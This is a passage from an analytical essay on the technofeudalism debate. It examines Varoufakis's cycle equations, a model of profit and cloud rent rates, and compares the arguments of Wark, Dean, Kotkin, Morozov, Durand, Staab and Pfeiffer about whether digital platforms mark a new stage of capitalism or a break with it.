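Varoufakis takes the method from the economist Richard Goodwin, who in 1967 described business cycles with a pair of differential equations, which are equations that give how fast each quantity is changing at a given moment. In Varoufakis's equations, π is the profit rate in the productive department, and ρ is the cloud rent rate, which is total cloud rent divided by what the owners of cloud capital spend on machines and wages. The stars mark thresholds, and α and β are positive constants that set the speed of change.

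dπ/dt = α(ρ − ρ*)

dρ/dt = β(π* − π)

Profits rise as long as the cloud rent rate is above its threshold, and the cloud rent rate falls as long as profits are above theirs. Although rents reduce profits in equation (2), Varoufakis argues that high rents also raise them by drawing capital out of ordinary production. In Marx's theory machines add no surplus, so the same surplus is then spread over less capital. If the firm in the example moves 20 of its 60 in machines into cloud capital while its wages and surplus stay the same, it earns 32 on an outlay of 80, and its profit rate returns to 40 per cent. Varoufakis also assumes that when profits are high, investors have built too much cloud capital and the return on it drops.

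In an example of how the equations work, the profit threshold is 30 per cent, the rent threshold is 20 per cent, and α equals β. Rents start at 25 per cent and profits at 30 per cent.

| Cloud rent rate | Profit rate | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 30% | Profits rise and rents fall |
| 20% | 35% | Both fall |
| 15% | 30% | Profits fall and rents rise |
| 20% | 25% | Both rise |
| 25% | 30% | The cycle begins again |

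Varoufakis describes these four phases in words, starting from the third row. The economy cycles through them forever because the quantity α(ρ − ρ*)² + β(π − π*)² never changes. Its rate of change is 2αβ(ρ − ρ*)(π* − π) + 2αβ(π − π*)(ρ − ρ*), and the two terms cancel. Plotted against each other, the two rates therefore trace a closed loop around the thresholds. As long as the thresholds are fixed, each cycle is the same size as the one before and the profit rate averages exactly π* over a full cycle, so nothing deteriorates from one cycle to the next.

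One sentence in the appendix contradicts this. It introduces ρ* as the level of cloud rent above which profits in the productive department fall, while the equation and the line just before it have profits rising there. If the sign were reversed, rents at 25 per cent would push profits below 30, lower profits would push rents up further, and the two would move apart without limit instead of cycling. The sentence is probably the mistake, since the account of the four phases agrees with the equation. Unlike the equation, though, the sentence matches Varoufakis's usual picture of platforms draining the rest of the economy.

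He often compares the system to predators and prey, with cloud capital as the predator. In the equations, however, the profit rate is the predator and the rent rate the prey, because the profit rate grows when the rent rate is high and then drives it down.

The cycle Varoufakis describes needs capital to move readily into the technofeudal department whenever cloud rents are high. But he also says that capital does not flow there freely, which weakens the mechanism. A latecomer may have to spend several times what the first company spent before it can collect any rent, and he says this is why Elon Musk bought Twitter instead of building a rival.

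### Why the collapse needs falling thresholds

Varoufakis predicts that the profit rate and the cloud rent rate will both sink towards zero. This depends on an assumption he adds to the cycle, that both thresholds fall as cloud capital accumulates. If the thresholds in the example stayed at 15 per cent for profits and 10 for rents, profits would keep swinging between about 10 and 20 per cent and rents between about 5 and 15.

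If the thresholds drift down slowly, the swings keep roughly the same size, so the model still does not quite produce the collapse Varoufakis describes. Once the thresholds are near zero, both rates are negative for about half of each cycle, and a negative cloud rent rate would mean that platforms were paying sellers to use them. Biologists' predator–prey equations avoid this problem because they multiply the two populations together, so neither can fall below zero. Varoufakis uses a simpler linear form, which would need another assumption to make the swings die away.

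Varoufakis begins his proof that the profit threshold falls by asking when additional cloud capital raises the cloud rent rate. He correctly finds that it does so if γ is less than η, where γ is machines' share of the cloud owners' outlay and η is the percentage by which rents rise when cloud capital rises by 1 per cent. Suppose the owners spend 80 on machines and 20 on wages and collect 30 in rent, so that γ is 0.8 and the rate is 30 per cent. Adding 10 per cent to their machines raises the outlay to 108. The rate then rises to 30.6 per cent if rents also rise by 10 per cent, to 33, but falls to 29.2 per cent if rents rise by only 5 per cent, to 31.5. Varoufakis later states the condition backwards when he explains the intuition.

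The next step fails. Varoufakis says that tech companies' wage bills will shrink because users do so much of the work. He concludes that γ and η will both rise, and that the profit threshold must therefore fall. But if both rise, we still don't know which will be larger. He also doesn't explain why a smaller wage bill should raise η. Neither γ nor η contains the profit rate of ordinary firms, so we cannot compare them to find the level of profit at which the cloud rent rate stops growing.

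The factors Varoufakis emphasises even push the rate in the opposite direction. If the owners in the example cut wages from 20 to 10 and still collect 30, their rate rises to 30/90, or 33.3 per cent. Unpaid users who improve a platform raise its rents without adding to its costs, which also raises the rate. He says that the other threshold, ρ*, must fall as ordinary industry becomes more mechanised, but he does not derive this.

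A simpler argument would serve him better. Cloud rent comes out of the surplus that productive workers create, so it cannot exceed that surplus. If the owners keep adding cloud capital faster than the surplus grows, the rate of return must eventually fall. This is close to his image of a parasite that weakens its host. But the argument assumes that the owners go on investing while returns shrink and that the machines don't become cheaper. Rowthorn and Husson criticized Mandel for the same assumptions.

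In *Can we escape AI slavery?*, Varoufakis (2026) gives another reason. Platforms collect large rents and pay few wages, so households have less to spend. Sellers' profits then fall, and so do the rents that depend on their sales. The equations do not include household spending, so they neither support nor refute this argument, which depends on the rents going unspent. If platform owners spend them on data centres, the money returns to the economy as orders and wages, much as Baran and Sweezy thought military spending had absorbed an earlier surplus.

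The prediction of collapse is therefore a conjecture that Varoufakis adds to the model. His main claim does not depend on it, because a new mode of production need not collapse.

### A matter of judgement

Near the end of the essay, Varoufakis concedes that whether the change is a break with capitalism or an extension of it is "a matter of judgement, not calculation", and he considers both views defensible within Marxism. He asks whether cloud rents are still secondary to profits or profits have become secondary to rents, and admits that company accounts can hardly settle the question. He also says that the present system is both capitalist and technofeudal. These are much weaker claims than the one in his subtitle, that capitalism has been killed.

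He defends the bolder name by arguing that Adam Smith announced a new society while its capitalist part was still small. He adds that Smith and Marx could reasonably have spoken of "industrial feudalism" or "market feudalism", but that a new word helped people see how much was changing.

The precedent is weaker than it looks. The English Parliament abolished feudal land tenures in 1660, and historians who follow Brenner find capitalist farming, with tenants who hired labour and competed for leases, well before Smith was born. If they are right, Smith was describing the larger part of the British economy, and his example does not justify naming a whole society after a small sector. Varoufakis's point is stronger for the rest of Europe, which he also mentions.

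### Wark's owners of information

The media theorist McKenzie Wark had already argued in *Capital Is Dead* (2019) that a new mode of production was emerging, and Varoufakis says that he drew courage from the book. In *The Vectoralist Class, Part II*, Wark (2016) divides the history of commodity production into three overlapping stages, each with its own pair of opposed classes. In the industrial stage these are capitalists and workers. In the latest stage they are "vectoralists", who control information and the channels through which it travels, and "hackers", such as scientists, programmers and artists, who produce new information.

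Wark thinks information is an unusual kind of property because it costs almost nothing to copy and one person's use of it does not prevent another's. Its owners therefore need patents, copyright and trademarks to keep others out. In the interview *Capital is Dead* (Wark and Gordon-Farleigh, 2020), she gives Apple as an example, since other companies assemble its phones and most of its value lies in intellectual property. Drug companies that own patents and leave the manufacturing to others are similar. She says Walmart has about as many data centres as distribution centres, and that they are the same size.

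Suppose a company owns the design and brand of a lamp, sells it for 100, and pays a factory 84 to make it. Making the lamp costs the factory 80, so the factory owner, a capitalist in the old sense, keeps 4. In Wark's account, the company is a vectoralist and keeps most of the remaining 16, and the capitalist has become a junior partner. Capitalism survives in this account, but it is subordinate to another system, as landlords were under capitalism.

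The example also shows why others call this capitalism. Wage workers make a commodity, and the brand owner sells it for more than it cost. Pal and Harris (2024), in *Capital is Dead. Long Live Capital!*, welcome Wark's attempt to find new concepts but doubt that "mode of production" is the right one. They argue that the term describes an entire epoch, which historians can identify only once the change is complete. They also consider it incoherent to speak of capitalism as one mode among several if, as Marx thought, it tends to take over everything. They see Wark's new infrastructure as following older patterns, such as the use of undersea cables by states and companies in nineteenth-century imperial rivalry.

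Wark's class of hackers is also broad enough to include a programmer on Google's payroll, who signs away what she writes in exchange for a salary, which is a labour contract. Wark replies that such work differs from factory work because it has to produce something new each time, but architects and engineers have long done that for wages. Varoufakis objects instead that control of information is only a small part of the owners' power, and that capital has changed its form rather than died.

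### Neofeudalism from the left and the right

The American political theorist Jodi Dean comes closer to claiming an actual return to feudalism. Her *Capital's Grave* (2025) rejects the Marxist assumption that history cannot go back to an earlier kind of exploitation. She traces the change to about forty years of neoliberal policy and gives technology less weight than Varoufakis does. Besides new lords and serfs, she describes political authority split among many powerful holders, a growing divide between rich centres and abandoned hinterlands, and a widespread sense of impending catastrophe.

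Dean's explanation is that methods rich countries once used in their colonies are now being used at home. In her account, owners increasingly gain wealth from rent, plunder and political control rather than from producing goods. She says 90 per cent of New York's app-based drivers are recent immigrants, and connects their exclusion from regular jobs with immigration law and imperialism.

Dean's account covers things that Varoufakis's equations leave out, including the decline of whole regions and the state's role. Its weakness is that Dean is unsure how literally to take the word "feudalism". The reviewer in American Affairs notes that she calls it an analytical lens in one place and the "operating system for the present" in another. As a lens it may be useful, but it cannot establish whether capitalism has ended. To defend the literal claim, she would have to show that people work for owners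 under legal compulsion or the threat of force. Immigration law does restrict which jobs drivers can take, but the drivers still earn their living by selling their labour for money.

Joel Kotkin, an American writer on cities and politics, uses a similar term from the right in his 2020 book on neofeudalism, subtitled *A Warning to the Global Middle Class*. In spiked's *AI is ushering in a techno-feudal future* (2026), he compares the heads of the technology companies with the barons who confronted King John at Runnymede in 1215. He argues that outside China, real power lies with a handful of companies that dominate the flow of information, although presidents and prime ministers appear to be in charge. He expects the established giants to keep their position even after AI shares crash, because their other businesses bring in a steady income.

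As evidence, Kotkin says that Apple, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are each worth more than Italy, Canada or Brazil. This compares a company's market value with a country's annual output, so it exaggerates the companies' size. Kotkin objects that too few owners have too much political influence, which can happen under capitalism and has happened before. He doesn't claim that they have a new way of taking the surplus from workers. Unlike the barons at Runnymede, who had soldiers and castles, Apple depends on public courts to enforce its patents. Kotkin's stronger point is that governments may be afraid to use such powers, and he cites Donald Trump's preference for light supervision of AI as an example.

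## The argument that this is still ordinary capitalism

Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology and politics, has made the fullest case against the feudal comparison, in 2022 and again in the French monthly *Le Monde diplomatique* in August 2025. The French economist Cédric Durand, whose book *Technoféodalisme* came out in 2020, three years before Varoufakis's, replied both times.

Morozov thinks Google and Amazon pass even a strict test for being capitalist firms, since they produce something, invest heavily and compete. He also thinks the test is wrong, because capitalism has always relied partly on force and political favour. If he is right about the companies, he hardly needs the second argument to show that they are capitalist.

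### What Google makes

Durand draws on the economist Duncan Foley, who compares the technology companies to the owner of a waterfall. Mill owners pay to use the water, so the waterfall's owner gets a share of the surplus without hiring anyone or making anything. Morozov answers that Google does not behave like a waterfall owner. Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised its research and development spending from 16.6 billion dollars in 2017 to 27.5 billion in 2020. Amazon spent 42.7 billion that year and employed over a million people.

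These figures count against the picture of an idle landlord, but Varoufakis doesn't defend it. In TRANSCEND's *Technofeudalism and the Future of Capitalism*, he writes that wealth now grows as returns on "gigantic investments in dynamic assets". This is an awkward concession, because most people call a return on investment in machines profit.

Morozov argues that Google makes a commodity, instant access to much of human knowledge, and gives it away to sell its users' attention to advertisers. He compares it with the music service Spotify, which also shows advertisements to non-paying users and studies their habits. In 2020 Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned 41 billion dollars, while Spotify lost 810 million. Morozov attributes the difference to the cost of raw material. Spotify spent about 10 billion dollars on music licences between 2006 and 2018, but Google pays nothing comparable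 for the web pages in its index. He concludes that Zuboff, who attributes Google's profits to the data it takes from users, has missed where much of the money comes from.

The comparison corrects an exaggeration, but two companies are too few to settle the matter. Google faces less competition in search than Spotify does in music, which could explain much of the gap between them. Spotify also made its first annual profit in 2024 while still paying the record labels.

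Whether Google's income is profit or rent depends partly on whether other companies could do the same thing. Morozov says they could, because Google doesn't own the pages it indexes, and a large investor such as Japan's SoftBank, with a fund of 100 billion dollars, could afford to build another index. But Microsoft has had the money for years, and its search engine, Bing, has never come close to Google's share. Durand explains such cases by a feedback effect. A search engine improves as more people use it, so the one with the most users performs best.

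By 2025 Morozov could point to much larger investments. *Where is Digital Technology Taking Us?* (Durand, 2025) summarises his newer article before replying to it. Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon planned to spend 320 billion dollars on AI infrastructure that year and were fighting price wars over AI services. In Morozov's view, they earn their money by selling production equipment to other companies, much as Siemens sells industrial machinery. The comparison suits cloud computing, where customers pay to use servers, better than it suits the lamp maker's fee of 15, which pays for a place in front of customers.

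### Two definitions of capitalism

Morozov's other argument goes back to a dispute in the 1970s about how capitalism began. The historian Robert Brenner argued that feudal peasants and lords had little reason to produce more cheaply, since the peasants could feed themselves and the lords lived on levies. In his account, capitalism began when changes in land ownership, first in England, left most people with nothing to live on but wages and made producers compete. Violence helped bring this about, but once the system was running, the pressure to cut costs was enough to drive it.

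The sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein defined capitalism as a world system in which rich regions (the core) draw surplus from poor ones (the periphery) through unequal trade and political power. By this definition, slaves on sugar plantations and wage workers in English mills belonged to the same system, and force has always been part of it.

Both sides could quote Marx. One chapter of *Capital* describes the origin of capitalism as the separation of producers from their means of production, and a later chapter describes conquest, looting and slavery overseas. Morozov sides with Wallerstein because of historical research since the 1970s on slavery, colonies, unpaid housework and cheap natural resources. Jacobin writes in the introduction to its interview with Morozov, *No, It's Not Techno-Feudalism. It's Still Capitalism*, that political dispossession looks like a departure from capitalism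 only if capitalism is defined too narrowly.

The two definitions lead to different verdicts on the same facts.

| | Brenner's definition | Wallerstein's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon cuts its delivery costs to stay ahead of Walmart | Capitalism | Capitalism |
| A company stops investing and lives on a monopoly that the state protects | A sign that capitalism is failing | Capitalism |
| A government rescue makes shareholders richer while output stagnates | Political plunder, outside normal accumulation | Capitalism |
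| A firm takes raw materials from a colony by force | A help to some capitalists, but outside the system's own logic | Capitalism |

An article in New Left Review makes the same point about Brenner's definition of capitalism as a system in which mainly economic forces make people work. Under that definition, political protection of monopolies, or control by algorithm, suggests "technofeudalism" or "political capitalism". Brenner has moved some way in this direction. In 2020 he described a long economic decline that American elites responded to with growing political predation.

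Wallerstein's definition has the same weakness as Braudel's, because nothing in the table could count against it. Morozov therefore wins this part of the argument by his choice of definition. It may still be the better definition for a historian of sugar or cotton. But anyone who uses it to show that platforms are capitalist should also say what the end of capitalism would look like, and Morozov says little about that.

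His first argument is stronger because it also holds on Brenner's terms. He points out that the best evidence for accumulation through innovation comes from the industry that Durand calls feudal.

### Durand and half of feudalism

Durand wants a definition of capitalism between Brenner's and the very broad one he takes from Braudel. He treats competition in production as essential to capitalism's growth, so a retreat from production matters, but a local retreat is not enough to count as refeudalisation. The Dutch Republic was the most advanced economy of the seventeenth century, and its rich families later turned from production to finance. Yet Dutch landlords did not go back to taking crops by force, and the families' money helped to finance industrial capitalism in England. Durand would speak of refeudalisation only if owners everywhere were giving up production as their source of surplus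 and something like feudalism's politically enforced levies were returning.

He describes any mode of production by how people work and how non-producers obtain part of what the workers make. He then takes a two-part definition of feudalism from the French medievalist Guy Bois, in which small individual production dominates and a lord collects a levy backed by a constraint of political, or extra-economic, origin.

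Durand accepts that the first part doesn't fit, and he calls it absurd to think that digital technology is taking us back to the Middle Ages. A medieval family grew most of its own food, whereas people today eat food that strangers grow and transport, and heat it with electricity from power stations run by other strangers. Marxists call this growing interdependence the socialisation of labour.

Mandel thought that once production was socialised, so that it depended on the shared knowledge of the whole society, private ownership would look more and more like an obstacle, and people could take over the system and run it themselves. Durand thinks that socialisation has become regressive. People depend on one another more than ever, but a few companies own the means by which they coordinate, so each person has less control. He borrows an idea from the philosopher Étienne Balibar, who imagines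 a "total subsumption" in which the market commands so much of life that people lose their personal autonomy.

Durand applies one part of Bois's definition, the levy, to platforms. Google's users gain access to a system rather than buying searches. The system collects information from them and uses it to guide them, so what they put in is hard to distinguish from what they get out. Companies enter such systems too, as when a supplier records its stock in Walmart's information system and the data there determine its orders. Platforms therefore earn money mainly from the social space they control, rather than from sales volume or margins. Durand concludes that their income is a fee or tax on other people's activity, closer to a road toll or a lord's levy than to a payment in a market exchange.

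The road toll is an odd comparison, since private companies run toll roads in many capitalist countries and drivers get the use of a road for their money. The lord's levy is a stricter test, because if a peasant refused to pay, the lord could use his own court to punish him or send men to take the grain. If the lamp maker refuses to pay the 15, the marketplace removes the lamps from its site. That may ruin the business, but the marketplace does not seize the lamps.

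Louçã (2026), in *Techno-feudal lords or oligarchy of data traffickers?*, adds that peasants depended on lords for protection as well as land. A marketplace offers its sellers some protection, such as against fraud, but under a contract that either side can end.

Durand could answer that the political constraint comes earlier, in the laws and state support that let a company keep its monopoly. His 2025 article leans toward this view. He describes the feudal element as dependence, a blurred boundary between economics and politics, and a drive to extend the domain one controls. His best example is money. Amazon, Walmart, Facebook and X plan to issue their own currencies, encouraged by the Trump administration, and some medieval lords also minted coins. A private currency that people had to use would come closer to lordship than a commission does, but these currencies are still only planned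 and depend on the government's permission. It is also unclear who dominates whom. In Jacobin's *How Big Tech Became Part of the State* (2025), one reading of Trump's inauguration is that the technology billionaires came to offer tribute, not to demand favours.

Only one of Bois's two parts is present, and only in a loose sense, so the word "feudalism" is hard to justify. Durand partly concedes this when he calls the resemblance "distant and incomplete" and invites others to propose better concepts. He can drop the word and still claim that the way owners obtain surplus is changing.

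### Castles and data centres

Durand's reply to Morozov's point about investment is stronger. He says that feudal lords also competed with one another and spent heavily on fortifications, war and feasts. Competition and large investments are therefore not enough to prove that a system is capitalist, because it also matters what the investments do.

Durand thinks that much of the spending on data centres, satellites and marketplaces is investment in the "forces of predation". In his view, it is closer to building a castle, which helped its owner take more grain but did not help anyone grow it, than to building a new loom, which made cloth cheaper. Morozov had already objected in 2022 that Durand never says exactly what these forces are. Durand took the idea of predation from the American economist Thorstein Veblen, who saw it as an instinct of capitalists in general, while Marx connected it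 mainly with feudalism. Morozov doubts that these two views can be combined.

The objection is fair, because without a clear criterion Durand can count any evidence in his favour, calling a platform a rentier if it invests little and a predator if it invests a lot. The castle and the loom suggest a criterion. Investment in data centres is productive in the ordinary sense if the companies that use them can produce more cheaply, even after paying for that use. It isn't if the data centres mainly help their owners collect larger fees from the same output. A single data centre may do both, so the test has to be the effects on the rest of the economy. Durand accuses Morozov of looking only at the technology companies, and cites weak investment and productivity in Europe and the United States, while admitting that these have several causes.

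The two men agree on more than their titles suggest. Neither thinks the Middle Ages have returned, and both say that technology companies innovate and that employers still exploit wage workers. Morozov accepts that Google's stores of data raise a real question of rent, and that digital companies lock in users, buy up possible rivals and spend heavily on lawmakers. Durand accepts that rivals can challenge these companies in their markets, and gives the example of MySpace, the most visited website in the United States in 2006, which Facebook soon displaced. He also says that capitalist competition itself produces the new monopolies. As American Affairs puts it in a review of the technofeudal books, it is easier to agree on the features of economic decline than on a concept for it.

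The remaining disagreement is largely about quantity. Durand ends his 2022 reply by saying that the system will have changed once appropriation, meaning income from levies, exceeds capitalist exploitation. He doesn't know whether this has already happened and says the statistics needed to test it don't yet exist.

Suppose that ten lamp makers each produce a surplus of 20, for a total of 200, and that each one selling through the marketplace pays it a fee of 15. If six do so, the fees come to 90, less than half the surplus. If a seventh joins, they come to 105, which passes Durand's threshold. But if the marketplace could provide its service for 6 per lamp maker, only 9 of each fee is rent. Even if all ten join, the rent comes to only 90, below the threshold, although every lamp maker now reaches its customers through one company. Durand doesn't say which way to count, or whether to include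 traditional ground rent and interest.

### Force, attention and property

Other critics focus on the lack of direct coercion. *Technofeudalism Is Just Capitalism* (2025), an essay in the journal *Catalyst*, describes the theories of Durand and Varoufakis as tamer versions of a familiar fantasy in which lords rule their serfs through direct coercion and ownership of an extremely scarce resource. Platforms may well own such a resource, but direct coercion is harder to find.

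According to *Beyond techno-feudalism* (Smyrnaios, 2026), the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis rejects the claims that users of cloud capital are serfs and that they work for it. He argues that feudal lords physically coerced people into unpaid work, whereas cloud capital does not coerce its users in this way. Companies do sell people's attention, but attention does not produce value in the Marxist sense, so taking it is different from taking labour. The French scholar Sébastien Broca similarly argued in 2017 that the idea of work has included conscious purpose since Marx, whereas people who search on Google want information and leave data behind unintentionally.

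Broca's point works well for searches but less well for the photographs and customer reviews that interest Varoufakis, because reviewers intend to produce reviews even if they don't intend to enrich Amazon. Vrousalis's objection is more general and badly damages the idea of "cloud serfs". It does much less damage to Durand's argument, which doesn't depend on users being workers and treats them more like a raw material from which companies make data.

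A critic in Bot Populi, an online magazine about digital politics, looks at the question from the global South. Ride-hailing drivers in cities such as Lagos, Dhaka and Manila are formally independent, but software sets their pay, scores them and penalises them. No law ties them to the platform, but they stay because they need the money and have no good alternative, which is the ordinary compulsion of a capitalist labour market. Content moderators in the Philippines and call-centre workers in South Africa are in the same position.

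The same critic argues that property law gives platform companies power over whole countries. Trade agreements require poorer countries to enforce patents and copyrights owned mostly by companies in rich countries. Drug, seed and software companies collected income this way before platforms existed. Unlike feudal lords, who had their own authority, platforms need states to enforce their contracts and protect their property.

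This is good evidence of continuity, but it doesn't quite show that the compulsion is purely economic. A patent is a legal ban on copying, and a government that signs a trade agreement under pressure is responding to more than market forces. Durand would call that a political constraint. Patents still differ from feudal obligations, because anyone with enough money can buy a patent, and it expires, while a serf's duties followed from legal status. By that standard, patents belong to capitalism, although they show how much capitalism depends on the state.

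The critic also relies on both older definitions at once, arguing that platforms are capitalist by Brenner's because they work through market dependence, and by Wallerstein's because rich regions extract value from poor ones. Platforms may well meet both definitions, but someone who adopts Wallerstein's can't also treat the absence of force as decisive, since capitalism as he described it involved a great deal of force.

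The historian Andrea Komlosy (2026), in *Rezension*, a review of the German edition of Varoufakis's book, finds his diagnosis strong but thinks "technofeudalism" is the wrong term. According to the review's opening summary, data centres and profits lie behind the cloud. The data centres don't count against Varoufakis, who describes cloud capital as a mass of expensive machines. The profits would count against him if we could tell that they are profits rather than rents. By Komlosy's account, Varoufakis counts platform owners as feudal lords because they receive rents. Rent is much too common under capitalism to support that conclusion, and he has since distanced himself from it.

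### Digital imperialism

Media scholar Nikos Smyrnaios also rejects "feudalism", but he proposes "digital imperialism" rather than a return to plain "capitalism". The idea comes from Herbert Schiller, Dan Schiller's father, who argued in the late 1960s that the information and culture industries were the economic core of American imperialism and its means of expansion. Smyrnaios thinks this has become truer as the technology and culture industries have almost merged and joined the military-industrial complex.

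His concept has five dimensions:

- the tendency of capital towards monopoly;
- a change in the make-up of the ruling elite, with a new bourgeoisie in Silicon Valley;
- the close involvement of the state and the military;
- rivalry between capitalist powers, above all the United States and China;
- the movement of public debate onto platforms.

Lenin would have recognised most of this list. The main difference is that he thought imperialism was the last stage of capitalism, while Smyrnaios sees it as a permanent feature with occasional acute phases. We are living through one of these phases now, and it is digital because the same companies supply tools for production and war and control the channels through which people form their opinions.

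This theory avoids one mistake of the earlier ones, since an acute phase can pass without a revolution. But it is difficult to disprove, because its five dimensions are loosely connected and support for it can be found in almost any decade. Monopoly, rivalry and military contracts fitted 1912 or 1960 just as well. Only the fifth dimension depends on digital technology, and Schiller had already said something similar about broadcasting. To justify the word "digital", Smyrnaios would have to show that control over platforms gives its owners a kind of political power that owners of television networks did not have.

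### Does continuity mean that nothing has changed?

Morozov concludes that capitalism "is moving in the same direction it always has been". One argument for this is that profit is hard to tell from rent. Accounts mix the two, and Marx's theory allows a firm without workers to earn ordinary profit, so the growth of platforms gives us no reason to think the system is different. Both premises are right, but the conclusion doesn't follow.

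Two hypothetical towns each have ten lamp makers, with the same wages, prices, output and total surplus of 200. In the first town, the lamp makers sell directly and keep the whole surplus. In the second, they all sell through one marketplace, which takes 150 and leaves each lamp maker 5 to replace its machines. The marketplace company also decides which lamps buyers see and how to invest most of the surplus. Statistics on total profits would not show this difference because they were not designed to record it.

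The example doesn't help Durand much either. A department store could have the same figures, and nobody would call that feudalism. The example shows that a large change can happen within capitalism, which is compatible with Morozov's view that the companies are capitalist. Morozov's essay argues against the claim of a new mode of production. He has to show more to refute the claim of a new stage, because a new stage keeps the core features of capitalism by definition.

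Ström argues in *Capital and Cybernetics* that neither Morozov's unchanged capitalism nor Durand's technofeudalism accounts for what is new about a capitalist sector built on computing machines. The technofeudal writers can also make a weaker claim. One of those Morozov criticised replied, in New Left Review's *Same as It Ever Was*, that feudal comparisons offer insight into the possibility that capitalism might be turning into something else. Showing that Google is still a capitalist firm today does not refute that claim.

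It is possible to find out how much of a platform's income comes from sellers' dependence on it, even if its accounts don't list that income separately. Suppose a law let the lamp maker take its reviews and customer contacts to any other marketplace. If the fee then fell from 15 to 6, the lamp maker had been paying the extra 9 because it couldn't easily leave. If the fee stayed at 15 because no rival could run the service for less, the whole fee was payment for the service.

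### Whose label misdirects politics

Almost everyone in this debate is on the left, and each side thinks the other's vocabulary will send people after the wrong opponent. Morozov fears that people who blame feudalism for monopoly, surveillance and political favours will end up excusing capitalism, as if it had been fair and productive before Google. The Jacobin review *We're Still Living Under Capitalism, Not "Techno-Feudalism"* (2023) likewise argues that the enemy is still capitalism, even if its form is new. The French economist Frédéric Lordon worries that people will want to break with only one version of capitalism.

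Varoufakis denies that he idealises the old system. In his 2026 essay defending the technofeudal hypothesis, he presents his argument as an analysis of how capital accumulates, not a moral complaint. He admits he had not imagined that Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, would embrace his book. Bannon's approval doesn't make the theory false, but it suggests that readers can take it as an attack on a few bad owners.

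Durand compares his position to Pascal's wager, the argument that one loses nothing by believing in God. If technofeudalism is wrong, the old criticism of capitalism still stands, and if it is right, the left has a new tool. But a political movement with limited time and allies can lose a good deal by following a mistaken theory, as his critics fear. His better reply is that the word "capitalism" can also mislead, because people who see only capitalism as usual may not notice that governments are losing the ability to manage their own data and money. Without quick action, he says, the anti-capitalist left will run out of strategic options.

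The critics also differ on what should be done. *Rival Ideas* (2026), from New Zealand's International Socialist Organisation, argues that Varoufakis's remedy amounts to a consumer boycott, which may help in particular campaigns but cannot overthrow an economic system. The writer in Bot Populi worries that the feudal label hides poor countries' dependence on rich ones and the racial hierarchies in digital work.

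In France the debate is about party strategy. Jean-Luc Mélenchon, the leader of the left-wing party La France insoumise, has called Durand one of his movement's key intellectual references. He hopes that a mobilised people will defeat the oligarchy in a "citizens' revolution" and found a Sixth Republic. Delamangue objects in *Mélenchon and Technofeudalism* that this gives "the people" the role that belongs to workers, who have special power because production depends on them. The technofeudal thesis can encourage this shift. In the version in ZNetwork's *Have We Entered a New Feudal Era*, the conflict between the owners of the cloud and their serfs has replaced the one between labour and capital as the central conflict.

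However, theory and strategy are only loosely connected. Mélenchon's critics accuse him of abandoning the word "capitalism", but his own term is "tributary capitalism". Louçã notes that the technofeudal writers agree on the diagnosis but not necessarily on what follows from it. Whatever the system is called, warehouse workers can stop Amazon's parcels and sellers can withdraw their goods, while a single shopper who closes an account will hardly affect its income.

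## The argument for a new stage within capitalism

Several writers accept that Google and Amazon are capitalist firms but think capitalism has changed enough to deserve a new adjective. They disagree about which one, and Morozov (2026), in *Max Weber in Silicon Valley?*, mocks the "adjective trade" that has flourished since the financial crisis of 2008. Besides platform and surveillance capitalism, he lists vulture, cannibal and crack-up capitalism. Most of these terms, he says, describe a striking feature of the present. But to count as a new stage, capitalism would need a new main source of profit, a new form of competition, a changed relation between owners and workers, and effects that reach the whole economy.

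### Owning a market and dominating one

The German sociologist Philipp Staab thinks competition has changed because the leading digital companies now own markets. He calls platforms "privately owned markets" in *The Rise of Digital Capitalism* (2017), and he developed the idea in his book *Digitaler Kapitalismus* (2019). A platform becomes more useful to each person as more people join, so buyers and sellers tend to gather on one or two sites. Once they depend on a site, its owner can set its margin more or less freely.

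Owning a market differs from dominating one. A company dominates the lamp market if it makes 80% of all lamps. It can charge more than a small firm could, but anyone with a workshop can still make lamps and offer them to shops. A company owns the lamp market if buyers and sellers meet on its site and follow its rules, even if it never makes a lamp.

The owner of a platform controls who can sell on it. To get rid of a newcomer, a dominant lamp maker has to undercut it or buy it, and both cost money. *Commodification and Disruption* recounts how Amazon undercut Diapers.com, an independent website that had turned down a takeover offer. Amazon subsidised its own baby products until investors lost confidence in Diapers.com and it had to sell. A rich retailer could have done the same in 1900, but if a newcomer sells on Amazon's own site, Amazon can just close its account.

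The marketplace's owner also controls ranking. Suppose two lamp makers sell on a site, each keeping 5 per lamp after the fee of 15. The one at the top of the search results sells 40 lamps a month, and the one below it sells 4, so the top place is worth up to 36 × 5, or 180 a month, to either of them. If the marketplace auctions the place, rival bids can push the price close to 180, leaving the winner and the loser with about 20 each. The marketplace can thus take most of what the sellers keep after the fee without changing the fee.

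The marketplace's control over prices is less direct. The lamp makers still set their own prices, but the marketplace's fee affects all of them. If the fee rises from 15 to 18, every seller must either charge more or keep only 2 per lamp. A dominant lamp maker can raise only its own price and wait to see whether its rivals follow. Uber goes further and sets the fare itself.

A lamp maker also knows only its own sales, while the site's owner can see every seller's sales and the searches that ended without a purchase. *Commodification and Disruption* draws on the legal scholar Lina Khan to describe how Amazon can watch which of its sellers' products succeed and then offer cheaper versions of its own. The sellers pay to test new products, and a success may lead Amazon to compete with them.

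Staab's idea separates owning a market from dominating sales within it, a distinction the word "monopoly" misses. A dominant lamp maker earns money only on the lamps it makes, so it has to beat its rivals, while the owner of the market collects 15 from whichever lamp maker makes the sale.

Companies have long owned private markets such as shopping centres, auction houses and stock exchanges, and Staab himself names the department store as a forerunner. But the landlord of a shopping centre can't rearrange the shops for each visitor. A more serious objection is that these controls give little power by themselves. A craft website with 2 per cent of lamp sales can also expel sellers, rank them and study their sales, but they would leave if it charged them 15 per lamp. To have much power over sellers, a company must dominate its market as well as own it. Staab gives examples of companies that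 do both, but he doesn't measure how many of their sellers could go elsewhere.

### Selling rather than making

Staab sees the novelty in how companies use computers. From the 1960s, they used them mainly to get more output from their workers. Since about 2000, he argues, Google, Amazon and Apple have used them mainly to make people consume more, and smartphones have become "warehouses in our pockets". He traces this to the 1970s, by which time most households in rich countries had the standard products. Manufacturers began to offer customised cars and running shoes, and needed to find the few people who would want each version.

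Sabine Pfeiffer, another German sociologist, turned a similar observation into a theory in *Digital Capitalism and Distributive Forces*, first published in German in 2021. Marx wrote about the productive forces, such as machines and skills, that let workers make more. Pfeiffer adds "distributive forces", which help owners sell what workers make. She divides them into advertising, transport and storage, and the control and prediction of sales. In her view, digital technology has changed these far more than it has changed production, and data have not become a new source of value. Workers still produce the surplus, but owners get it only when someone buys the product.

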